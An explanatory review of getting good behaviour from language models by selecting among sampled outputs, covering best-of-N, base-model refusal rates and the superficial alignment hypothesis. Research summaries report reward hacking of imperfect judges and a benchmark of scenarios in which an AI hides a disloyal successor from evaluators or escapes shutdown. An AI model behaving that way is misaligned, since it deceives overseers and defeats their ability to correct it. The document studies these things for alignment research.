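# Getting reliably good behaviour from a language model by selecting among its outputs, without retraining it

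## What does it mean to select good behaviour instead of training it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its makers usually train it in two stages, first to predict text from a large collection of documents and then to behave like a helpful and safe assistant. Selection can replace the second stage or add to it. The operator leaves the model unchanged, draws several answers to the same request, and returns one that passes some check. A model often produces good answers before anyone has trained it to behave well, so picking them out might be enough.

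Selecting among a model's outputs belongs to a wider family of methods that researchers call inference-time alignment. Inference time is when people use the finished model, while its weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. Alignment here means making the model's outputs match what people want.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of them at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

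$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt (the text the user supplies), $y$ is an answer of $H$ tokens, and $\pi$ is the model. The model gives a probability to every possible continuation of a prompt, sensible or not, and sampling draws one of them. If 70% of the probability for some dangerous request lies on refusals, then about seven in ten answers drawn from the same model are refusals and the other three are not.

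Another way to generate text is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, so in principle it gives the same answer to a given prompt every time. Power sampling draws whole outputs in proportion to their probability raised to a power above one, which favours outputs that were already likely.

Pretraining first sets these probabilities. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, writes that it usually uses 5 to 50 trillion tokens of text or more. It produces a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. In Lambert's example, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base model, also correctly names Bush,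 then gives his dates in office and stops.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. In the classic recipe, developers first fine-tune the model, or train it further, on example conversations. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that gives higher scores to the answers people prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score higher. A penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, keeps the model from drifting too far from where it began. Post-training therefore shifts probability from some answers to others, while selection leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and discards some of the answers it samples.

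### Which behaviour counts as good

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an aligned system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful system makes a clear attempt at the task. An honest one gives accurate information and admits uncertainty, including about its own abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory text and politely declines to help with tasks like building a bomb. They acknowledged that these aims conflict, that the best behaviour is a compromise between them, and that what people count as harmful varies with culture and context.

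The conflict also arises outside dangerous requests. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. With a prompt meant to make it helpful, GPT-3 answered "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions. The scoring counts that reply as truthful but uninformative, so a filter that checked only for truth would keep all of those replies.

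Selecting a single best answer requires a single ranking, so somebody has to decide how much helpfulness to give up for how much safety. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) treats setting this trade-off as a technical problem, which developers otherwise solve by tuning a number by hand.

### Three claims that can fail separately

A candidate is one of several outputs sampled for the same prompt. A judge is whatever scores or accepts candidates. It can be a reward model, a set of software tests, a person, or the language model itself. In some methods, the model evaluates its own half-written answer and backtracks. Best-of-N draws N candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Rejection sampling draws outputs one at a time until the judge accepts one.

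The case for getting good behaviour this way comes down to three claims.

1. Coverage: on the prompt in question, the model gives good outputs substantial probability.
2. Recognition: something can tell the good outputs from the bad ones.
3. Dependability: choosing among samples makes the result reliably good, across prompts and over time.

Coverage is a property of a model on one prompt, whereas the base rate, the share of a model's unselected outputs that are good, averages over many prompts and can hide the ones where good outputs hardly ever appear. In *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied this for safety, using the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench test set. The less likely a safe answer to a request was, the more candidates best-of-N needed to find one.

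In Yuan and colleagues' tests, best-of-32 cut Llama 3 8B's share of harmful answers from 14.4% to 8.7%, and doubling the candidates to 64 left it at 8.9%. A 1B model went from 66% to 44% and also levelled off there. By comparison, a 1B model that had been through Meta's post-training gave harmful answers to 0.8% of the requests without any selection. The first two models may not be raw base models, because the paper lists them as base models but labels the unselected rows "SFT", the usual abbreviation for supervised fine-tuning. The plateaus also don't show whether safe candidates were missing or the reward model failed to select them.

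That second possibility, a failure of recognition, can happen even when coverage is nearly perfect. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) proved this with a small construction in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*. A model proposes each of a hundred possible actions equally often, and only one is bad, so 99% of its proposals are good. But a judge with no information about which action is bad can't reliably do better than chance at spotting it, and drawing more samples doesn't provide that information.

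The same work tests both claims on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, though evidence about correct reasoning bears only indirectly on conduct. A single attempt by GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the tasks. With eight attempts, at least one was correct on 79.0% of tasks, a figure called pass@8 (pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct). The judge, which could not see the hidden tests that decide correctness, picked a correct attempt on 76.4%. So 21% of the tasks had no correct attempt to pick, and on another 2.6% the judge picked a wrong attempt when a correct one was available.

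The judge does not always recognise good candidates that well. When the candidates came from a different model, Qwen3.6-27B, it recovered only 24% of the available gain. Showing it more of the surrounding code raised that to 40% on the same candidates. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports a similar gap. Majority voting and reward models stopped improving before 100 samples, while coverage kept rising to nearly perfect.

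Using a judge can also make results worse through reward hacking, which means choosing outputs that score well with the judge but are not good. Generating more candidates gives this more chances to happen. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-N with an imperfect reward model can get worse once N passes a critical size. They also proved that coverage and the reward model's error together limit the best result any such method can guarantee, no matter how much computing it uses.

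Even when a model has fair coverage on average and a perfect judge, selection can be undependable because prompts differ. Raman, Asi and Kale (2025), in *ABoN*, give an example with two prompts, one on which 95% of outputs are good and one on which 5% are, for an average of 50%. If half the outputs were good on every prompt, 25 candidates would all be bad about once in 33 million tries. On the 5% prompt, 25 candidates are all bad 28% of the time. Raman and colleagues draw 10 samples for each prompt and give the remaining 30 of the 50 to whichever prompt still lacks a good candidate. This lowers the failure rate on the hard prompt to roughly 13%, which is still far from dependable.

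The chance of at least one failure also grows with use. A system that gives a bad answer once in a thousand conversations has about a 63% chance of giving at least one over a thousand independent conversations. Errors add up similarly in a task with many steps. Sunkaraneni and colleagues bound the chance of failure by the number of steps times the chance of failure at each, so a task with a hundred steps, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, could fail up to 10% of the time.

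A system that finds no acceptable candidate can abstain by returning no output. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) accounts for this by calculating the chance of success as the chance that the judge accepts an answer multiplied by the chance that an accepted answer is correct. Abstaining is harmless when someone asks for a bomb recipe, but it can be harmful when someone asks whether two medicines are safe together.

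### What leaves the model unchanged

A method counts as selecting good behaviour instead of training it if it changes neither the model's weights nor the data that produced them. Prompting meets this definition. Askell and colleagues put 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant, totalling 4,600 words, before their models' input. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. The larger models lost little or none of their ability at tasks such as writing code.

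Sampling several outputs and selecting one leaves the model's weights unchanged. Guiding tokens during generation does too, though it is a less clear case of selection. A guided method adds a weighted reward to the log-probability of each possible next token and samples from the adjusted probabilities. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) goes further and inserts a few extra tokens, which it finds by following the reward model's gradient (the direction in which its score rises fastest). Guidance can produce answers that plain sampling would almost never produce, which is much of its appeal when the model's own candidates are poor. Success with guidance is therefore weaker evidence than success with plain sampling that good behaviour was already probable.

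Fine-tuning doesn't count as selection, however few examples it uses, because it changes the model. The term "rejection sampling" can mislead readers because it has two meanings. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that in current training jargon it means generating candidates, keeping the best and then fine-tuning the model on them. Older papers use it for best-of-N, which leaves the model unchanged. Askell and colleagues also tried "context distillation", which does change the model, because it trains the model to behave as if their long prompt were always present.

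Filtering or adding to the pretraining data also doesn't count as selection, even though nobody changes the weights afterwards. *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, a forum post, advocates one such method, safety pretraining, which adds clearly marked examples of good behaviour to the pretraining text. A base model made that way may well have excellent coverage, but that coverage comes from training.

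Selecting outputs usually still involves training another part of the system. Nakano and colleagues used about 16,000 human comparisons to train the reward models that selected among the answers. "Without retraining" refers only to the model that writes the answers, so a method can fit that description however much work went into the judge.

### Early history

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used best-of-N mainly to test which automatic scores of summary quality stay reliable as selection gets stronger. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries of a Reddit post, kept the one with the highest score and asked people how good it was. ROUGE, an older score based on word overlap with a human-written summary, stopped being a useful guide sooner than their reward models did, and at a lower level of quality. They called best-of-N an inefficient way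 to optimise.

A year later, Nakano and colleagues used selection in WebGPT, a model that answers questions by searching the web. They had it produce 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one that the reward model ranked highest. People preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the same 175-billion-parameter model 68% of the time. With reinforcement learning against the same reward model, the figure was 58%, and combining the two methods added little. Nakano and colleagues noted that part of selection's advantage may come from the task, because 64 attempts can visit many more websites than one.

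Both teams sampled from models that they had already fine-tuned on human examples. GPT-3 could not have operated WebGPT's browser otherwise, because it had never seen the commands. These results show that selection can improve a model that already does its task reasonably well, but they don't show how well it would work with a base model.

Best-of-N has since become common. Lambert writes that related techniques are often used in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query. Recent theory is also more favourable to best-of-N. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proved that a well-tuned version is optimal under mild conditions if the goal is to win pairwise comparisons.

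The superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed in *LIMA* (2023), is the best-known statement of the idea that good behaviour is already in the base model. Under this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment training mostly teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with users. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that the hypothesis's key terms never had precise definitions. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,000 examples and did not test selection.

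## How often does a base model behave well?

Selection depends on how often a base model gives a good answer when sampled. This rate is easier to measure than what the model has learned, which is the subject of the superficial alignment hypothesis. Researchers have measured refusals of dangerous requests, choices in hypothetical dilemmas and a few kinds of honesty, and the rates vary widely. The base model Pythia 12B, for example, refused 13% of harmful requests with one prompt and all of them with another.

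### Refusing harmful requests

In a 2024 test, three base models refused an average of 48% of harmful requests, and the chat versions of the same models refused 90%. Many researchers used to assume that models learn to refuse only in post-training, since a program that continues web text has no obvious reason to refuse. The small team that ran the test used Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B (the last number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights). They gave the models 100 harmful instructions from a public test set called JailbreakBench, each formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

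The team used greedy decoding, so they saw one answer per request, and the 48% is the share of requests on which that answer was a refusal. Selection depends instead on the chance that a random sample for a given request is a refusal, which the 48% doesn't measure. Suppose a model complied with two requests under greedy decoding, so that both counted as failures. If it would refuse the first in 40% of random samples, ten samples would include at least one refusal 99% of the time. If it would refuse the second in only 1% of samples, ten would include at least one refusal about 10% of the time.

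Refusals from Qwen and Gemma often read like a chatbot's, while LLaMA 1's were short and blunt. Some of LLaMA 1's were what the team called incompetent refusals, in which the model claims that it doesn't understand the request or can't help. Pythia 12B, an older model with openly documented training data, gave more of these. It refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt only marked who was speaking. When the prompt also said that an AI assistant was giving a curious user helpful, detailed and polite answers, Pythia refused 100%, often incompetently.

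An incompetent refusal does no harm, but it says little about how the model would behave if it were more able. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) has an extreme case. An untuned model refused every one of 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, a West African language. An AI judge rated 96% of those refusals as low quality, and the model was also unhelpful on 74% of harmless prompts. It could barely write Hausa, so it could barely write anything harmful in Hausa. (The paper calls this its base model, meaning the model before the study's own fine-tuning, which may not be the same as a model that has only learned to predict text.)

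More recent models refuse at similar rates to the first three, and more competently. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set to the base versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama refused 55% and Qwen 61%. They also gave both models 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a set designed to catch models that refuse questions that only sound dangerous. Llama refused 0.8% of these and Qwen 5.2%, so neither model was refusing everything.

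An answer that opens with a refusal is not necessarily safe. Yu and colleagues looked for refusals in the first 150 characters of each answer and had a safety classifier judge the same answers separately. Of Llama's 159 answers, 88 opened with a refusal and the classifier marked 77 as harmful. Those counts add up to 165, so at least six answers were in both groups. Either the classifier was wrong about them or the model refused and then helped anyway.

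The table gives the share of answers that the classifier marked as harmful, which varies more with the choice of requests than with the choice of model. The XSTest row uses a different part of that set, 200 harmful requests worded much like the harmless ones.

| Source of the harmful requests | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 52.9% | 7.5% |
| HarmBench | 48.4% | 32.7% |
| XSTest | 64.5% | 61.5% |

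On AdvBench, more than nine in ten of Qwen's answers are already safe, so selection could improve little, but on XSTest most of its answers are harmful. AdvBench has been public since 2023, so Qwen's training data may include its requests, or chatbots' refusals of them. LLaMA 30B, an older model, gave harmless answers 82% of the time in tests of a selection method called RAIN, which used a third set of prompts. There is no single base rate for harmful requests in general, so each of these figures applies only to the model and prompts tested.

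### Choosing between two actions

Declining to explain bomb-making is a narrow kind of good behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied what a base model does when the prompt casts it as an AI with something to gain from behaving badly. They trained 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch so they could control what the data contained. They then had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, write 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and textbooks about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' specification, or make it loyal to the AI's own values and hide this from evaluators.

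Tice and colleagues measure what they call the alignment prior, the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when a prompt tells it to act as a particular persona, such as an AI assistant. It resembles coverage, but describes a persona across many situations, while coverage describes a single prompt.

The table shows how often each of four versions of the model picked the misaligned action. The versions differ in what their training text contained about AI.

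| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up about 1% of the text. Tice and colleagues built them around the situations in the article questions. They wrote none for the textbook questions, so documents about the same situations can't explain the fall from 40% to 6%. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones. Their explanation is that many of the added documents show an AI considering the bad option and turning it down, while the filtered model had seen almost nothing about how an AI might act when the stakes are high.

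The difference persisted after all four versions went through the same post-training. When the team then prompted them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on ordinary text still picked the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the version trained with the well-behaved examples.

Much of the ordinary base model's 45% could be confusion, because it is close to the 50% a model would score by guessing between the two options. A model that always picked the first option would also score 50%, because the team asked every question in eight formats and reversed the order of the options in half of them. The 45% therefore doesn't show that an ordinary base model betrays people nearly half the time. The lower scores in the table are more informative, since no model gets to 9% by guessing.

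The questions also deliberately make the bad option tempting. It offers resources or an escape from shutdown, and in the successor example it includes a reason for choosing it. Users rarely give a model an argument for deceiving them, so the questions may overstate how often bad behaviour would occur in normal use. They could also understate it, because every question supplies a good answer that a base model writing freely would have to come up with itself. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that single questions with two options are simplistic and measure inclination, not the ability to carry out a plan. They also couldn't afford to train each version more than once, so nobody knows how much the figures would change on a second run.

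*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) supports the general finding with a different method and measure. Its base models produced harmful completions for 9.9% of a set of adversarial prompts. Adding reflections on safety to the pretraining text reduced that to 2.9%, and a variant of the method reduced it to 1.0%.

### Sticking to a correct answer

Base models may be less prone than the assistants made from them to one form of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which is abandoning an answer because the user objects. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with up to 72 billion weights, on multiple-choice exam questions. The base models already leaned towards an opinion stated in the prompt, and leaned further when the source was more credible, but the tendency to give up an answer when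 the user pushed back in conversation came from post-training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result, that abandoning a correct answer when a user simply challenges it is largely absent from the base models where researchers could measure it.

This means post-training can lower the rate of one kind of good behaviour while raising others. Base models aren't necessarily more honest overall, though. Post-training also made every model in the first comparison favour its own answers by a wider margin.

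### Why a text predictor can produce an assistant

A base model can answer like an assistant even though nobody trained it to be one. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give an explanation that they and others at Anthropic have found useful. To predict how a story continues, a model has to represent what the characters know and want, and to predict a forum thread, it has to represent the people posting. Pretraining therefore produces a model that can simulate many characters, which they call personas. A prompt laid out as a conversation with a helpful AI makes a helpful character the likely next speaker, and such a character usually won't help someone build a bomb. On this account, post-training mostly refines one of these personas, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to several earlier writers.

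This account can explain a figure like 48%. A short prompt fits many possible speakers, including a careful assistant, a careless one and a stranger on a forum who happens to know the answer. Sampling picks one of them, usually early, because once an answer starts by complying, the model predicts more compliance. Two candidates for the same prompt can therefore behave completely differently, and selection depends on such differences. The account would also explain why one sentence about a polite assistant affected Pythia so much, since it narrowed down the possible speakers, although the model was still too weak to write the polite one well.

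*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in the internal activity of two post-trained models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, that corresponds to being the assistant. When the researchers pushed the base versions along the same direction and had them complete sentences describing themselves, the completions tended to describe helpful kinds of people. The assistant's link with being an AI appeared later, in post-training. If that is right, the assistant in a base model is mostly a helpful person.

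Other evidence comes from cases where fine-tuning a model on one behaviour changes others. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes also talks about harming humans. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that the model learns to act like the sort of character who would slip security holes into someone's program. When the training prompts openly ask for insecure code, the same code implies nothing bad about the character, and the wider misbehaviour goes away. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned assistants on stories about a human adviser who gives good advice until the person asking turns rude, and then gives subtly harmful advice. The assistants took on traits of the adviser they resembled. However, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found the insecure-code effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models.

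Most of this evidence comes from post-trained models, and one comparison suggests a limit to how far it applies to base models. Marks and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user is about to flip a coin to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. The model had to predict how the coin landed. In one case it gave the outcome that led to the preferred task a probability of 88% and the other outcome 1%. Its base model typically gave each about 50%. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, likewise found that base models from several families have a small or near-zero preference for harmless tasks when they predict the user's words, and that this preference emerges in post-training.

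A fair coin lands heads half the time, so the base model was making the better prediction. But the result suggests that a base model's good conduct is limited to the lines it writes for a well-behaved character and doesn't constrain the rest of the text. An operator who relies on a base model gets good behaviour only while the text is likely to continue with a well-behaved speaker.

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an AI system's behaviour the persona explains. On one view, the model is like an operating system that runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the characters. On the opposite view, the model has goals of its own, which the Assistant persona hides. On an intermediate view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that switches personas to serve some end, such as keeping users engaged. They think that much heavier post-training could make the persona account less accurate.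 The operating-system view is the usual one for base models. If it holds, choosing among a base model's answers amounts to choosing among characters, and a judge mainly needs to recognise a decent one.

### The first attempts to prompt for good behaviour

Askell and colleagues already relied on this in 2021 with their prompt of 14 example conversations, which they tested on base models of up to 52 billion weights. For one test they wrote about 200 comparisons, roughly 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and everything else. Each comparison had a better and a worse response, and they checked whether the model gave relatively more probability to the better one. Larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt. Adding the prompt raised scores and made them improve more with size, including on harmlessness.

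They also had the models continue 1,000 openings taken from web text, half of them toxic. Without the conversations, larger models wrote more toxic continuations after both kinds of opening, but toxicity appeared to fall with size when the conversations were included. Size seems to have made the models better at continuing in the manner of the text they were given, good or bad.

Neither test gives a base rate for conversation. Picking the better of two written responses is easier than writing a good one. Askell and colleagues noted the irony that their models scored highest on honesty but made things up when people talked to them. They also had people compare answers from different models, but left out models with no prompt because those would probably not have kept to the dialogue format. A prompt with one example conversation did worse than the full set of examples. Later prompts for base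 models, such as URIAL, also use a few worked examples.

Schreiber and Goldstein cite a finding that formatting changes with no effect on meaning can shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A base rate measured with one template may therefore not hold when the model is deployed with another. Schreiber and Goldstein test base models with unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, because completing a sentence doesn't require the model to follow instructions.

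### Are recent base models clean evidence?

All of this assumes that a base model has learned only from text that people wrote for reasons other than training models. That was roughly true in 2021. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the web has filled with chatbot transcripts, many of which contain refusals. A model that learns to predict those transcripts also learns to refuse. Some developers also shape the pretraining data deliberately. According to its technical report on Qwen2, Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write pretraining text and mixed instruction data into pretraining. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to make unsafe outputs less likely. Even Tice and colleagues, who wanted control over their data, included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions so that their models would know the format.

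The selection of models for testing is also biased. Yu and colleagues used an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B in their main experiments because the base version did not reliably follow the instruction format. Base models that work well with a chat layout may be those with the most chat in their training data.

Older models give a rough idea of how often a model refuses after training on ordinary text alone. LLaMA 1 7B learned from data that predate ChatGPT, and it still refused about half of the harmful requests, so chatbot transcripts can't be the whole explanation for refusals. One of the researchers who ran that test guessed that the model had learned this from people online, who very often say they can't help because they don't know how. That would fit the incompetent refusals. But LLaMA 1 and Pythia are also less capable than the newer models, so comparing old with new can't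 separate the effect of chatbot text from the effect of ability.

The experiment by Tice and colleagues is better evidence, because they changed the data and kept the model's design and size the same. In their tests, removing most of the text about AI made the models behave better, whereas the usual worry is that such text makes base models look better behaved than they really are. A base model learns from the many polite refusals in chatbot transcripts, but also from the many scheming machines in fiction and safety research. Documents added near the end of base training changed the model's choices more than documents spread throughout it, even though the late additions were much smaller. Developers often save their best data for the end, so a modest amount of instruction data there could change a base model's behaviour considerably.

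An operator who plans to select among a model's answers can ignore the contamination, since a refusal copied from a chatbot is as useful as any other. But it is a serious problem for the broader claim that learning to predict text is enough to produce good behaviour, because some of these base models have in effect had a little post-training already. The base rate also depends on the topic, the prompt and the pretraining data, so a published figure for one combination is a poor guide to another. The operator would have to measure the rate again on the requests, format and model they mean to use.

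## Does post-training add good behaviour or bring out what is there?

Post-training makes a base model refuse harmful requests much more often. It might only make refusals the model could already write more likely, or it might teach the model to decline requests it could not handle before. The difference matters because selection can only return responses that the base model sometimes produces.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls bringing out existing behaviour elicitation and adding new behaviour creation, and argues that fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning can each do both. Fine-tuning on very good examples can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify what was there. The distinction is blurry in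 practice because a model gives every answer some probability, but an answer that turns up once in a billion samples is effectively out of reach for someone who has to find it by sampling.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, post-training almost entirely brings out what is already in the model. Zhou and colleagues reasoned that if alignment mostly teaches a model which format to use with users, a small set of examples should be enough. To test this, they fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, most of them from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and called the result LIMA. People compared its answers with other models' on 300 new prompts and rated LIMA's at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time. They rated LIMA's at least as good as those of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human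 feedback, 65% of the time.

The results on safety were weaker. Only 13 of the 1,000 training prompts were toxic or malevolent, and their answers declined some or all of the request. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the user's bad intent was implied rather than stated.

LIMA showed that a little training can have a large effect, but not what the training had changed. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined this token by token in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They generated answers with the chat version of Llama 2 7B using greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base version the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. Over 1,000 prompts, the chat model's token was the base model's first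 choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. The tokens that ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", along with words used in refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The differences were largest near the start of an answer.

These percentages make the base model look better than it is, because at every step it was continuing text that the chat model had written. On its own, a base model may never write a polite opening. Lin and colleagues note that it often repeats the question or makes up new ones. Calling the changed tokens "stylistic" also understates how much some of them matter. When the request is dangerous, whether the answer starts with "sorry" or "Here" can determine whether it is safe.

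Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same effect with a fixed prompt called URIAL. The 1,011-token prompt has general instructions about being helpful, honest and harmless, followed by three example questions and answers. One example asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole some money. The answer comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests something better. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and ChatGPT scored safety on 200 adversarial prompts. Llama 2 70B averaged 3.33 with a bare template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above its chat version's 4.67. The smaller Llama 2 7B reached 4.33 with URIAL, just short of its chat version's 4.47.

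The safety scores rose the most. Llama 2 70B went from 1.50 to 4.96, and the chat version scored 5.00. The 7B model went from 1.57 to 4.29, and to 4.97 when the prompt had eight examples. The 70B model still scored 4.88 when the only example was about renewable energy, so its high score didn't depend on having a refusal to copy. The instructions at the top of the prompt probably produced most of the improvement.

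LIMA and URIAL are both from 2023 and used models that are now several generations old. Later work has looked more closely at what the base model contributes. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) fine-tuned base models on answers alone, which shows a model what an assistant's answers look like but not which answer belongs with which question. After this training, people accepted 90% of the answers that Gemma 2 9B gave to new instructions. When some of the training answers were refusals, the models refused unsafe requests nearly as often as models trained on matched questions and answers. They must therefore have learned much of what makes a request dangerous in pretraining, although the refusals explained the rule behind them, which would have given the models a hint.

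### Where a change of style isn't enough

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that the early experiments tested problems that a change of style can fix. They fine-tuned base models on growing numbers of examples and sorted the remaining mistakes by type. Formatting improved quickly and levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more examples.

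They also gave one copy of Llama 3 8B the 1,000 LIMA examples and another copy 1,000 maths problems. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the maths copy got 46.5%. But GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers to the same questions 84.4% of the time. A preference test can therefore miss a large gap in ability, and most of the evidence for LIMA came from preference tests.

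A higher score after training doesn't show that training created the ability, though. In An and colleagues' tests, the untuned Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly newer model, solved 55.7% of GSM8K problems when the prompt included eight worked examples. The two studies used different models and prompts, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the model trained on 1,000 maths problems may partly have learned to write out the steps.

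Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, applied a similar test to safety. They trained a base model to imitate its chat version but changed only the output layer, which converts the model's final internal state into a score for each possible next token. They call whatever the model gained this way superficial. The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B.

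| Version of Llama 2 7B | Maths problems solved (GSM) | True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | Harmful answers (AdvBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
| Base model with the URIAL prompt | 4.9% | 41% | 7% |
| Fine-tuned on the LIMA examples | 5.8% | 42% | 84% |
| Output layer retrained | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
| Full chat version | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |

Retraining the output layer removed all of the harmful answers and the toxic output, but closed only about half of the gap in maths. On TruthfulQA it nearly matched the chat version for this model, but with the 13-billion-weight model it scored 55% against the chat version's 71%. In one maths answer, the retrained model set out the cost of each kind of pastry in neat steps, as the chat version did, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

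For refusals, the base model's internal state already held enough information to distinguish harmful requests, and a prompt could bring out most of the effect without training. General examples of assistant-style answers, from LIMA, didn't bring it out and made the 7B model comply more often. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that scores zero on it may also refuse harmless ones.

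### How much information does a base model need?

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues propose a definition that would let people measure superficiality. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. If the program can also use a pretrained model, the complexity becomes

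$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the score to reach, $\theta$ is the model's weights and $P_\theta$ is a program with access to them. In these terms, the hypothesis is that, for many useful tasks, a program that reaches $\delta$ would have to be very long without the model but can be short with it.

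Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs in several ways and measured their lengths. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, and others contained compressed training examples or a small set of extra weights. Standard software libraries didn't count towards the length. These lengths are upper limits on the shortest length, since a shorter program may exist.

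The programs were often tiny. On their own, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program, the size of one ImageNet picture, raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs did not do substantially better.

Reaching a base model's best performance could take a much longer program. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, needed one of about 6.2 gigabytes before its maths score stopped improving. Olmo 3 7B needed roughly 0.6 megabytes for maths and 3 megabytes for a test of following instructions. After the same models were post-trained, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it much easier to reach.

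Post-training for both models included training data for the maths and instruction tests, so some of the fall in complexity may come from practice on those tests. Post-training also raised the best score any program achieved, from 58.4% to 82.8% on maths for SmolLM3. Elicitation alone wouldn't explain that unless there is a better program for the base model that nobody found.

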